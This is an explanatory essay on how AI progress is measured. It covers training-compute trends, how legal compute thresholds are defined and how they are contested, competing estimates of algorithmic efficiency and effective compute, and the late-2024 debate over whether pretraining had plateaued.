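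Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a different current figure. It reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold. At that rate compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the total increase since 2020 is about 10,000 times. This trend covers only the top five language models. For another analysis, Epoch AI used 63 frontier models published from 2018 onwards, excluding fine-tuned versions of existing models.

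Most of the fivefold annual growth in training compute comes from increased spending. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.2, so together they account for roughly all of the growth.

Estimates of how fast training compute grew over the same years depend on which models the analyst includes. In Sevilla and colleagues' data for 2016 to 2022, the doubling time is 5.9 months for regular-scale models and 10.7 months for large-scale ones. Carbon dioxide's growth rate also changes over time, so a changing rate is not a defect in itself. But Scripps and NOAA agree on the carbon dioxide curve even though they select data by different rules.

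### What counts as training

A multiplication is easy to define. It is much less clear which multiplications belong to the training of a given model.

The simplest complication is the number format. Chips can store numbers in 32 bits, 16 bits or fewer, and using fewer bits makes calculations faster but less accurate. OpenAI, Epoch AI and the European Commission all count operations equally whatever the format, which keeps the count simple but ignores differences in precision. The format also affects compute estimates based on hardware, because a chip's peak speed is different for each format. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained on one chip for a week, and Epoch AI notes that its compute estimate could change by a factor of four depending on the format used, which was not reported.

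Developers also train many models that they never release. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final training run, because papers often don't report the others. Epoch AI likewise excluded experimental runs from its estimate of what OpenAI's released models had cost to train.

The choice between counting every training run and counting only the final one can affect an estimate more than any other source of error. One entry on OpenAI's 2018 chart is Neural Architecture Search, a project in which Google researchers used a program to try 12,800 networks and find a good design. OpenAI counted all of them and got 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training a single trial network took 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting only the final run would make the total hundreds or thousands of times smaller, even if the researchers trained the winning design for longer than the trials. Both rules are defensible, because the whole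 search produced the result but the finished product is one network.

Synthetic data, which is text that another model has written, creates a similar problem. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that trains on private synthetic data must count the compute that generated it, including any samples it threw away. If the data is public, that compute need not count. Suppose a company trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, and that these are the best tenth of 20 trillion tokens written by a model with 500 billion parameters. Using 6ND for training and 2N per token for writing, the totals are

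training: 6 × (10 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

writing: 2 × (500 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The same model's total is about 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the company keeps the data private, but 1.2 × 10²³, about 170 times lower, if it publishes all 20 trillion tokens. The higher figure is twice the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk".

When developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, a practice called distillation, the Commission also leaves the larger model's training compute out of the small model's total, even though the small model may inherit much of the larger model's ability.

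There is also no agreed way to count fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. Epoch AI records its compute in a separate column, while the Commission adds it to the cumulative total. Reinforcement learning also uses compute to produce the many attempts a model makes at a task before its developer adjusts it. The Commission's general rule is to count everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, which would include these attempts, but it excludes the training of reward models, the separate models that score them. For models without systemic risk, it counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which leaves it unclear whether discarded attempts count.

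### The thresholds in law

Lawmakers have used training compute to regulate AI despite these gaps. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and that the Commission may designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk. Anyone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

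In the United States the usual threshold is 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced it when no model on the market had reached that level. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same number. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) compares the laws. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", and its strictest rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. SB 53 has no equivalent of the Commission's detailed list of what to leave out.

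New York's RAISE Act at first explicitly covered distilled models and set a minimum of $100 million in compute costs. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording, which Illinois and a draft federal bill also follow.

These thresholds are fixed, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, or tenfold about every 17 months. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its successor, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 50 times the EU threshold. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI counts only publicly announced notable models whose compute it can estimate, and says that for thresholds far below the frontier the true number could easily be four times as high.

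Pressure to change the EU threshold came early. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to lighten the burden on their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can amend the threshold and must do so when technology requires it. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. Other researchers at the centre suggested adding a model's "reach" as a criterion, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory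 threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made the same argument that autumn when he attacked a draft safety bill written by Anthropic that would set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Sacks said it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Sacks worries that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance and small ones could not.

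### A poor proxy but a cheap filter

The Center for Data Innovation objects to any training-compute threshold, wherever it is set, and sees no strong technical basis for definitions that rely on one. As training becomes more efficient, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, and distillation lets them skip most of it. Reasoning models, which work through long chains of text before they answer, shift much of the compute from training to use. Two equally capable models can therefore fall under different rules. The Center wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

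The best argument for keeping a compute threshold is that developers can calculate compute from the training plan, before there is a model whose capabilities can be tested. The Commission expects an estimate accurate to within 30 per cent, and it requires notification as soon as the developer knows that a model will exceed the threshold. According to Epoch AI, compute also still correlates with benchmark scores, though less predictably when models differ in design and data. A regulator can use compute to decide which developers to question, and then examine capabilities directly.

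A compute threshold works as a filter only if the law provides a way to correct its mistakes. In the EU, providers can contest the presumption that applies above the threshold, and the Commission can designate models below it. Wrongly excluded models are harder to correct for, because a company has an incentive to object when it thinks the rules wrongly cover it, while a capable model trained with little compute stays outside the rules until somebody notices it.

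Raising the threshold, the most popular proposal, would fix only one of the two errors. It would exempt models that have fallen behind the frontier, but it would also exempt more of the distilled and efficiently trained models that are as capable as those that worried lawmakers in 2023. Whether that matters depends on the law's purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its threshold should rise as they improve. The American state laws aim to prevent mass casualties, and a model does not become safer because a rival has trained a bigger one, so the case for raising their thresholds is much weaker.

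### Training compute and the five tests

Training compute does best on the test of scale, because a count of FLOP is a ratio scale. The unit is also defined without reference to a particular chip, but "training" has no comparable definition, so the company could cut its EU total 170-fold by publishing its data. The quantity has also changed somewhat over the years, because private synthetic data and reinforcement learning now add kinds of computation that AlexNet's total did not include.

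Independent methods of estimating a model's training compute agree closely when its developers disclose the training details, as AlexNet's did, but poorly when they don't. There is also no single value for the whole field. Analysts have to choose which models to plot, and that choice alone can nearly double the estimated time it takes training compute to double.

Even a perfect count of training compute would measure the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. Chinchilla outscored Gopher although the two used similar training compute. A molecule of carbon dioxide absorbs the same infrared light today as it did in 1958, whereas better algorithms keep raising the performance developers get from each FLOP.

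## Effective compute

Effective compute is an attempt to correct training compute for better methods. It multiplies the FLOP in a training run by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date:

effective compute = physical FLOP × efficiency gain since the reference date.

An efficiency gain of 3 means that a developer can now reach a given level of performance with a third of the FLOP it took at the reference date. Suppose that in one year the FLOP in the largest training runs rises fourfold and efficiency rises threefold. Effective compute then rises 12-fold (4 × 3), or 144-fold over two such years. A developer still using last year's methods would need 12 times last year's FLOP to train a model as good as this year's.

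Anyone who knows the training details can calculate the training FLOP. The efficiency gain is harder to determine because researchers can't measure or calculate it directly and have to infer it from how well models perform.

### Matching AlexNet with less arithmetic

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much less compute later methods needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of test images. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the FLOP each one used to reach that accuracy.

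EfficientNet, a 2019 network, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the data and half the arithmetic per pass. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown about 1.7-fold a year. For the period up to 2018, the gain was 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by the 300,000-fold rise in FLOP on OpenAI's earlier chart to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, but called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

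The figure of 44 depends partly on when AlexNet's developers stopped training. They made 90 passes through the data, but the network had already reached 78.8 per cent accuracy after 62. Had they stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The choice of performance threshold can matter much more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the estimated pace might vary by a factor of about ten between an easy threshold and a difficult one. The pace also differed between tasks. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in three years in machine translation.

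"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" describes its estimate of a 44-fold gain in training efficiency as probably too low. Its method counts only gains made after a capability exists, so it leaves out the advances that made AlexNet possible.

### Adding time to the loss formula

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a statistical model instead of new training runs. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. They then took the Chinchilla loss formula and let parameters and data become more productive each year. With t for the years since a reference date,

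effective parameters = N × e^(nt)

effective data = D × e^(dt)

L = E + A/(effective parameters)^α + B/(effective data)^β.

Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate n + d when N and D stay the same, and doubles every ln 2/(n + d) years. The fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. Pooling the ten versions of the formula that best predicted held-out results gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Efficiency would grow 256-fold a year at the fast end of that range and 1.6-fold at the slow end.

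Extrapolating the central estimate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. FLOP grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Ho and colleagues were wary of the 22,000-fold figure because no model in their data matched another while using even 10,000 times less compute.

Their formula also assumes that every laboratory is equally efficient in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories differ, and that they choose how much compute and data to use partly based on the quality of their methods. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of the gains from methods to data, and the estimate of progress is too low. If better methods lead laboratories to use less data, the estimate is too high. In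 one of Whitfill's simulations, true progress was 45 per cent a year, but the estimate was 16.5 per cent in the first case and 93 per cent in the second.

It is hard to know which case applies, but estimates of β, the exponent for data, offer a clue. Controlled experiments give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The formula for the rate of progress has β in its denominator, so if β is nine times too small, the estimated rate is nine times too high. Correcting the whole estimate by that factor would lengthen the doubling time from eight months to more than six years. However, Whitfill calls the factor a first-pass figure, and the two values of β could differ for other reasons.

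### The estimates of 2025 and 2026

Text-prediction scores are a narrow measure of what recent models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore used a capability score that combines results from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b,

where k is the return to extra compute and b the quality of a model's methods and data. To find k they needed models of different sizes built to the same recipe, and had only three such families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

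The result depends on k, which differs across the three model families. LLaMA 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly gain and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold one, and their intervals together span 1 to 50. Using the models with the best methods for their date instead of the most capable models raises the central estimate from 6 to 9.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes a small experiment. The researchers took a published model recipe and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer recipes only 3.7 times. Together they made it about 15 times more efficient, or 1.57 times a year, well short of the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains would give.

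Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects further estimates, including one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and one by Scher, both from 2025. It also gives its own best guess, which, unlike most of the others, is meant to cover training after pretraining.

| Estimate | Published | Yearly efficiency gain | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (images) | 2020 | 1.7× | none given |
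| Ho and colleagues (text prediction) | 2024 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 2025 | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (benchmark scale) | 2025 | 6× | 1–50× (across families) |
| Scher | 2025 | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 2026 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× (one standard deviation) |
| Epoch AI (best guess) | 2026 | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The narrow interval in the sixth row applies only to that experiment's recipes, data and benchmarks. The researchers expect other benchmarks, such as coding tests, to give very different numbers.

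If efficiency rose tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. In Epoch AI's comparison, the two designs do not look different enough to explain such a gain. Better data must account for part of it, which is why *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for the improvement that added compute does not explain.

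Distillation inflates the remainder further. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Counting only the small model's FLOP gives an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold. But training DistilBERT required BERT first, and distillation would not have produced a model thirty times better than BERT with BERT's compute.

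### An exchange rate that depends on scale

Effective compute converts FLOP used with newer algorithms into the equivalent FLOP with older ones. The definition works cleanly only if the conversion rate is the same for small and large training runs, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives evidence that the rate varies with scale.

The researchers first tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain one component at a time. In ablation experiments, they replaced individual parts of a small modern transformer with older versions and measured the extra compute needed to reach the same loss. Most parts contributed less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer itself, gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold, compared with 21.7-fold if the separate gains were multiplied together. Even after they added generous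 estimates from the literature for better data, tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs, the total stayed below 100-fold.

They then trained models over a range of sizes. Before the transformer, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token after another. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. By contrast, a transformer without its main post-2017 improvements fell behind the modern version by about the same factor at every size.

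Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers multiplies efficiency by 352. Switching from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's, which also matters more in larger runs, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. In logarithmic terms, 88 per cent of it comes from the two changes whose effect depends on scale.

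Measured algorithmic efficiency can rise steadily every year without any new algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical world that switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only builds bigger transformers. If the transformer is N times more efficient than the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times at the scale of 2025, the usual method records a further tenfold improvement in algorithms between those years, even though the algorithms stayed the same. Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with their own curves. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains 63 per cent a year in efficiency when measured against an LSTM. The same models stay a constant two times more efficient than an ordinary dense transformer, so the yearly gain against that baseline is zero.

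The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact factors. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Epoch AI objects to extrapolating from them over five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The reconstruction would then explain less of the factor of 22,000, and the source of the rest would again be unknown.

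### Two reference scales, two histories

In a made-up example of how scale dependence affects the record of effective compute, physical FLOP grows fourfold a year for two years. In the first year, researchers find a method that multiplies effective compute by 4 in small training runs and by 2 in large ones. In the second year, they find a method that does nothing for small runs and multiplies effective compute by 10 in large ones.

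| | Start | After year 1 | After year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical FLOP | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Efficiency, small runs | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Effective compute, small-run reference | 1 | 16 | 64 |
| Efficiency, large runs | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Effective compute, large-run reference | 1 | 8 | 320 |

Two correct calculations of growth in effective compute show opposite trends because they use different references. Growth slowed sharply, from 16-fold in the first year to fourfold in the second, when measured against the small-run reference, but sped up from eightfold to fortyfold when measured against the large-run reference.

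Economists know this problem from price indexes. Suppose the price of bread doubles and the price of computers halves. A household that spent 90 per cent of its budget on bread and 10 per cent on computers would pay 85 per cent more for the same goods (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.85). A household that split its budget evenly would pay 25 per cent more. The measured rate of inflation can therefore depend on whether a statistician uses the basket from an early year or a late one.

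Statisticians compiling a price index can at least look up the prices of both baskets and publish an average of the two results. AI researchers lack half of the equivalent data, because nobody has trained an LSTM with 10²⁵ FLOP and nobody is likely to pay for one. They therefore have to extrapolate to compare older and newer algorithms at the scale people care about.

### Improvements after training

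Developers also improve models after pretraining, for example by teaching them to use a search engine or follow instructions. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to express these improvements in terms of compute too. Calculating their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, takes four steps.

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
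2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would be needed to reach p* without it.
4. The gain is C′/C.

One survey of published results estimated how much extra training compute would match the gain from improving a model after its original training. Its examples include Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the improvement was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Many of the survey's figures are lower bounds of this kind. Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase, and adapting the model typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training,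 although some methods made each answer much more expensive.

The effective-compute gain from an improvement depends on the test used to measure it. Further training on human instructions and preferences, which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, was equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 3,900 for following instructions and by more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, but gave no gain on many more. Careful data cleaning combined with majority voting, in which the model answers a question many times and submits the most common answer, was equivalent to a factor of more than 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks and more than 6 on two science benchmarks.

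If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is then fine-tuned as InstructGPT was, its effective compute is at least 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP for instruction following but still 10²⁴ FLOP for many other language tasks. An average would depend on how much weight each kind of task gets, which the definition of effective compute doesn't specify. A single multiplier seemed reasonable because extra pretraining compute tends to improve performance on all kinds of tasks. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a gain equivalent to five times the compute on one benchmark need not be as useful overall as five times the compute.

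### A trigger for safety tests

For a while, Anthropic used effective compute to decide when a model had changed enough to require new tests for dangerous capabilities, since raw FLOP would not have reflected better methods. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, from September 2023, defines "scaling" to include algorithmic improvements as well as more compute. As quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the policy required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to keep track of fine-tuning.

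The October 2024 version loosened this. Anthropic would "routinely" check whether six months had passed or effective compute had risen more than fourfold since the last full assessment. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticises the change because "routinely" sets no deadline.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) states both conditions more exactly. It required a full assessment if a model did notably better on automated tests in risky domains, by an amount equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. The policy said it measured these improvements in calendar time because Anthropic did not yet have a metric for their effect. Davidson's table shows why such a metric is hard to develop.

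How often a fourfold trigger would go off depends on the efficiency gain, which is disputed. If FLOP grows fourfold a year and efficiency twofold, the low end of Epoch AI's range, effective compute quadruples every eight months. If efficiency grows fiftyfold, the high end, it quadruples about every three months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect in February 2026. It replaced the sections on capability assessment, which had contained the trigger, with a safety roadmap and risk reports subject to external review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, keeps that structure.

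### Judged by the carbon dioxide tests

Effective compute does worse on the five tests than the raw FLOP count it was meant to improve. It can't be defined separately from the instrument that measures it, because an efficiency gain exists only relative to an old method, a scale and a measure of performance. The quantity has also changed over time. Researchers derived it first from image labels, then from text prediction and then from a mixture of benchmarks, and the gains differ between them. Independent methods do not reproduce it, and differences in the yearly rate compound. Over five years, a yearly gain of a factor of 1.57 becomes a factor of about 10, while a yearly gain of a factor of 10 becomes a factor of 100,000.

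Effective compute is a ratio scale only while the exchange rate between algorithmic improvements and compute is constant. A FLOP count has a true zero, but without a constant exchange rate, "12 times as much" effective compute has no fixed meaning. A single value also cannot represent overall progress when the same training step has the same effect as multiplying compute by thousands on one task and has no effect on another.

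Analysts infer effective compute partly from model performance, so unlike parameter counts and FLOP counts, it cannot independently explain that performance. Suppose a company trains two models a year apart with 10²⁵ FLOP each, and the second scores much higher. An analyst concludes that efficiency has risen, and raises the second model's effective compute by just enough to account for the score. It would then be circular to say that the model scored higher because it had more effective compute. Physicists can measure carbon dioxide independently of temperature and then estimate how much warming it causes.

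An efficiency gain estimated on one kind of task can still be tested by using it to predict scores on another, and it would have some explanatory value if the prediction held. This may often work for pretraining, since extra compute helps with most tasks, but the InstructGPT figures suggest that it will often fail for what developers do afterward.

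## The late-2024 debate over whether pretraining had reached a plateau

In November 2024, three news organisations reported within five days of each other that the leading AI companies were getting less improvement than they had hoped from bigger pretraining runs. Until then, developers had counted on extra pretraining compute to make models better at nearly everything. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic replied that they saw no sign of a halt.

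### The reports of November 2024

The Information published the first report, headlined "OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows". It concerned the model that OpenAI called Orion internally and later released as GPT-4.5. Employees who had tested Orion found it better than OpenAI's existing models, but the improvement was smaller than that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (9 November 2024). The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* said that the gains were in language and that Orion did not consistently beat its predecessor at programming.

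Reuters followed on 11 November with *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left that year to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His remark mattered because he had been an early advocate of scaling. Three unnamed sources also said that the major laboratories had run into delays and disappointing results while trying to surpass GPT-4.

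Bloomberg's report of 13 November, which NDTV carried as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, extended the story to three companies. OpenAI's Orion had done poorly on coding questions outside its training data, partly because the company had too little code to train it on. Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than the previous version, but not by as much as its size and cost seemed to warrant.

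Sutskever spoke on the record, but the accounts of disappointing models came from anonymous sources. Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg gave a loss, a FLOP count or a benchmark score for any of the models.

### The replies, and Sutskever in December

On 10 November an OpenAI employee who posts as Adam.GPT wrote that the traditional scaling laws, which concern training larger models for longer, were "absolutely still a thing", as quoted by the Marketing AI Institute. The employee added that models like o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had opened a second dimension of scaling, when the model is used. Sam Altman wrote, "There is no wall."

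On a podcast released on 11 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called scaling laws "empirical regularities" rather than laws of the universe. He said he would bet on them continuing, but named running out of data as one thing that could derail progress. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* quotes him as saying that Anthropic saw no evidence of levelling off.

Sutskever returned to the subject in December, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He argued that compute keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, but data does not, because there is only one internet. He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said the field had reached "peak data". According to a news report reposted by Low (2024), Sutskever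 also thought existing data could still take AI further. The December argument was a forecast about the supply of data, whereas the remark to Reuters concerned results that laboratories already had.

Both sides had something to gain. Safe Superintelligence was working on an alternative to scaling up pretraining, while OpenAI and Anthropic needed investors to pay for the next round of scaling.

### Four different claims

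"Pretraining has hit a wall" can mean at least four things, and people on both sides moved between them without notice.

| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it | What was public in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss had left its predicted curve | Final losses of the new models, set beside forecasts made before training | No losses for Orion, the new Gemini or Claude 3.5 Opus |
| Loss was on the curve, but users gained less from each step | Scores of successive models on the same tasks, with the compute each one took | Anonymous accounts of internal tests |
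| Data or money was running out | Stocks of unused text, token counts, training budgets | Estimates of the supply of text, executives' cost figures, anonymous accounts |
| Companies had found a better use for compute | Gains from the same spending on pretraining and on other methods | A preview of o1 and OpenAI's results for it |

Sutskever's word "plateaued" fits either of the first two rows, and his NeurIPS talk fits the third. The OpenAI employee was defending the loss curve. Altman's four words do not specify any quantity.

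### What the loss formula predicts

The Chinchilla loss formula, with the corrected constants, predicts the size of the gains from more compute. If training compute rises tenfold from Chinchilla's level and then tenfold again, parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so each step multiplies both by √10, or about 3.16.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Fall |
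|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | – |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.035 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss remaining above the floor E, which is about 1.82. The second increase therefore lowers the loss only two-thirds as much as the first, although it adds ten times as much compute. Per extra FLOP, the second increase lowers the loss about one-fifteenth as much as the first.

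So the formula predicts that a laboratory spending ten times as much will get a smaller improvement than last time. To show that the formula had failed, the laboratory would need a final loss clearly higher than the one in the table's last row, and the reports of November 2024 included no such figure.

The formula could also hold during a data shortage. Suppose the developer can find no more than 1.4 trillion tokens and has to put all the extra compute into parameters. The two falls in loss then shrink to 0.045 and 0.020, and the loss cannot go below 1.892, however large the model. To outside observers, this would look very much like a plateau.

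One leaked comparison of Orion with GPT-4 sounds more damaging, but it can't show whether the scaling trend was failing or Orion's run was just unfinished. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reported that Orion matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training and ended up only modestly better. Orion was released as GPT-4.5, which took about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, so it had used about two and a half times as much compute as GPT-4 by the time it matched it. But a model partway through a long run usually looks worse than one that has completed a shorter run, because its learning rate has not yet come down. Hoffmann's team attributed Kaplan's overestimate of the best model size to this effect.

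### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as a research preview. It was the largest model the company had trained, and no single cluster had enough compute for it. According to notes published as *GPT 4.5*, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the team had to use several clusters because it was aiming for another tenfold jump. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's launch prices.

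*OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that Altman warned users in advance that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks". OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes more natural conversation, broader knowledge and fewer made-up facts. In OpenAI's safety ratings for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously, GPT-4.5 fell back from medium to low, below the company's reasoning models. *On GPT-4.5* criticizes OpenAI for saying that its largest model ever was "not a frontier model". GPT-4.5 was at the frontier in training compute but not in its performance on hard tasks.

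The disappointment that newspapers had reported was greatest in coding. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and regarded this as a disaster.

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fit a line between pretraining compute and benchmark scores using Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. When the line was extended from GPT-4 to ten times as much compute, GPT-4.5 fell on it or slightly above it. This is decent evidence that scaling still improved benchmark scores, but weaker evidence that nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI built GPT-4.5 about two years after GPT-4 and should have had better methods as well as more compute. A model that benefited from both ought to score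 well above a line that accounts only for compute.

Direct evidence on loss came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). They cover 13 base models (models that have only been pretrained), tested on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that the models had not trained on. Log-perplexity, the measure used, is another name for the loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens.

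overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives about 0.876 for GPT-4.5. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, ten times the compute lowered log-perplexity by about 0.034, which raised the typical probability assigned to the correct next token from about 40 per cent to about 42 per cent.

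It is harder to say whether that was as much as it should have been. A later OpenAI model reached 0.76, so the floor for this code must be below that, and GPT-4 must have been at least 0.15 above the floor. If a tenfold increase removed a third of the excess, as Chinchilla's exponents imply, GPT-4.5 should have improved by at least 0.05, so by this rough estimate it fell short.

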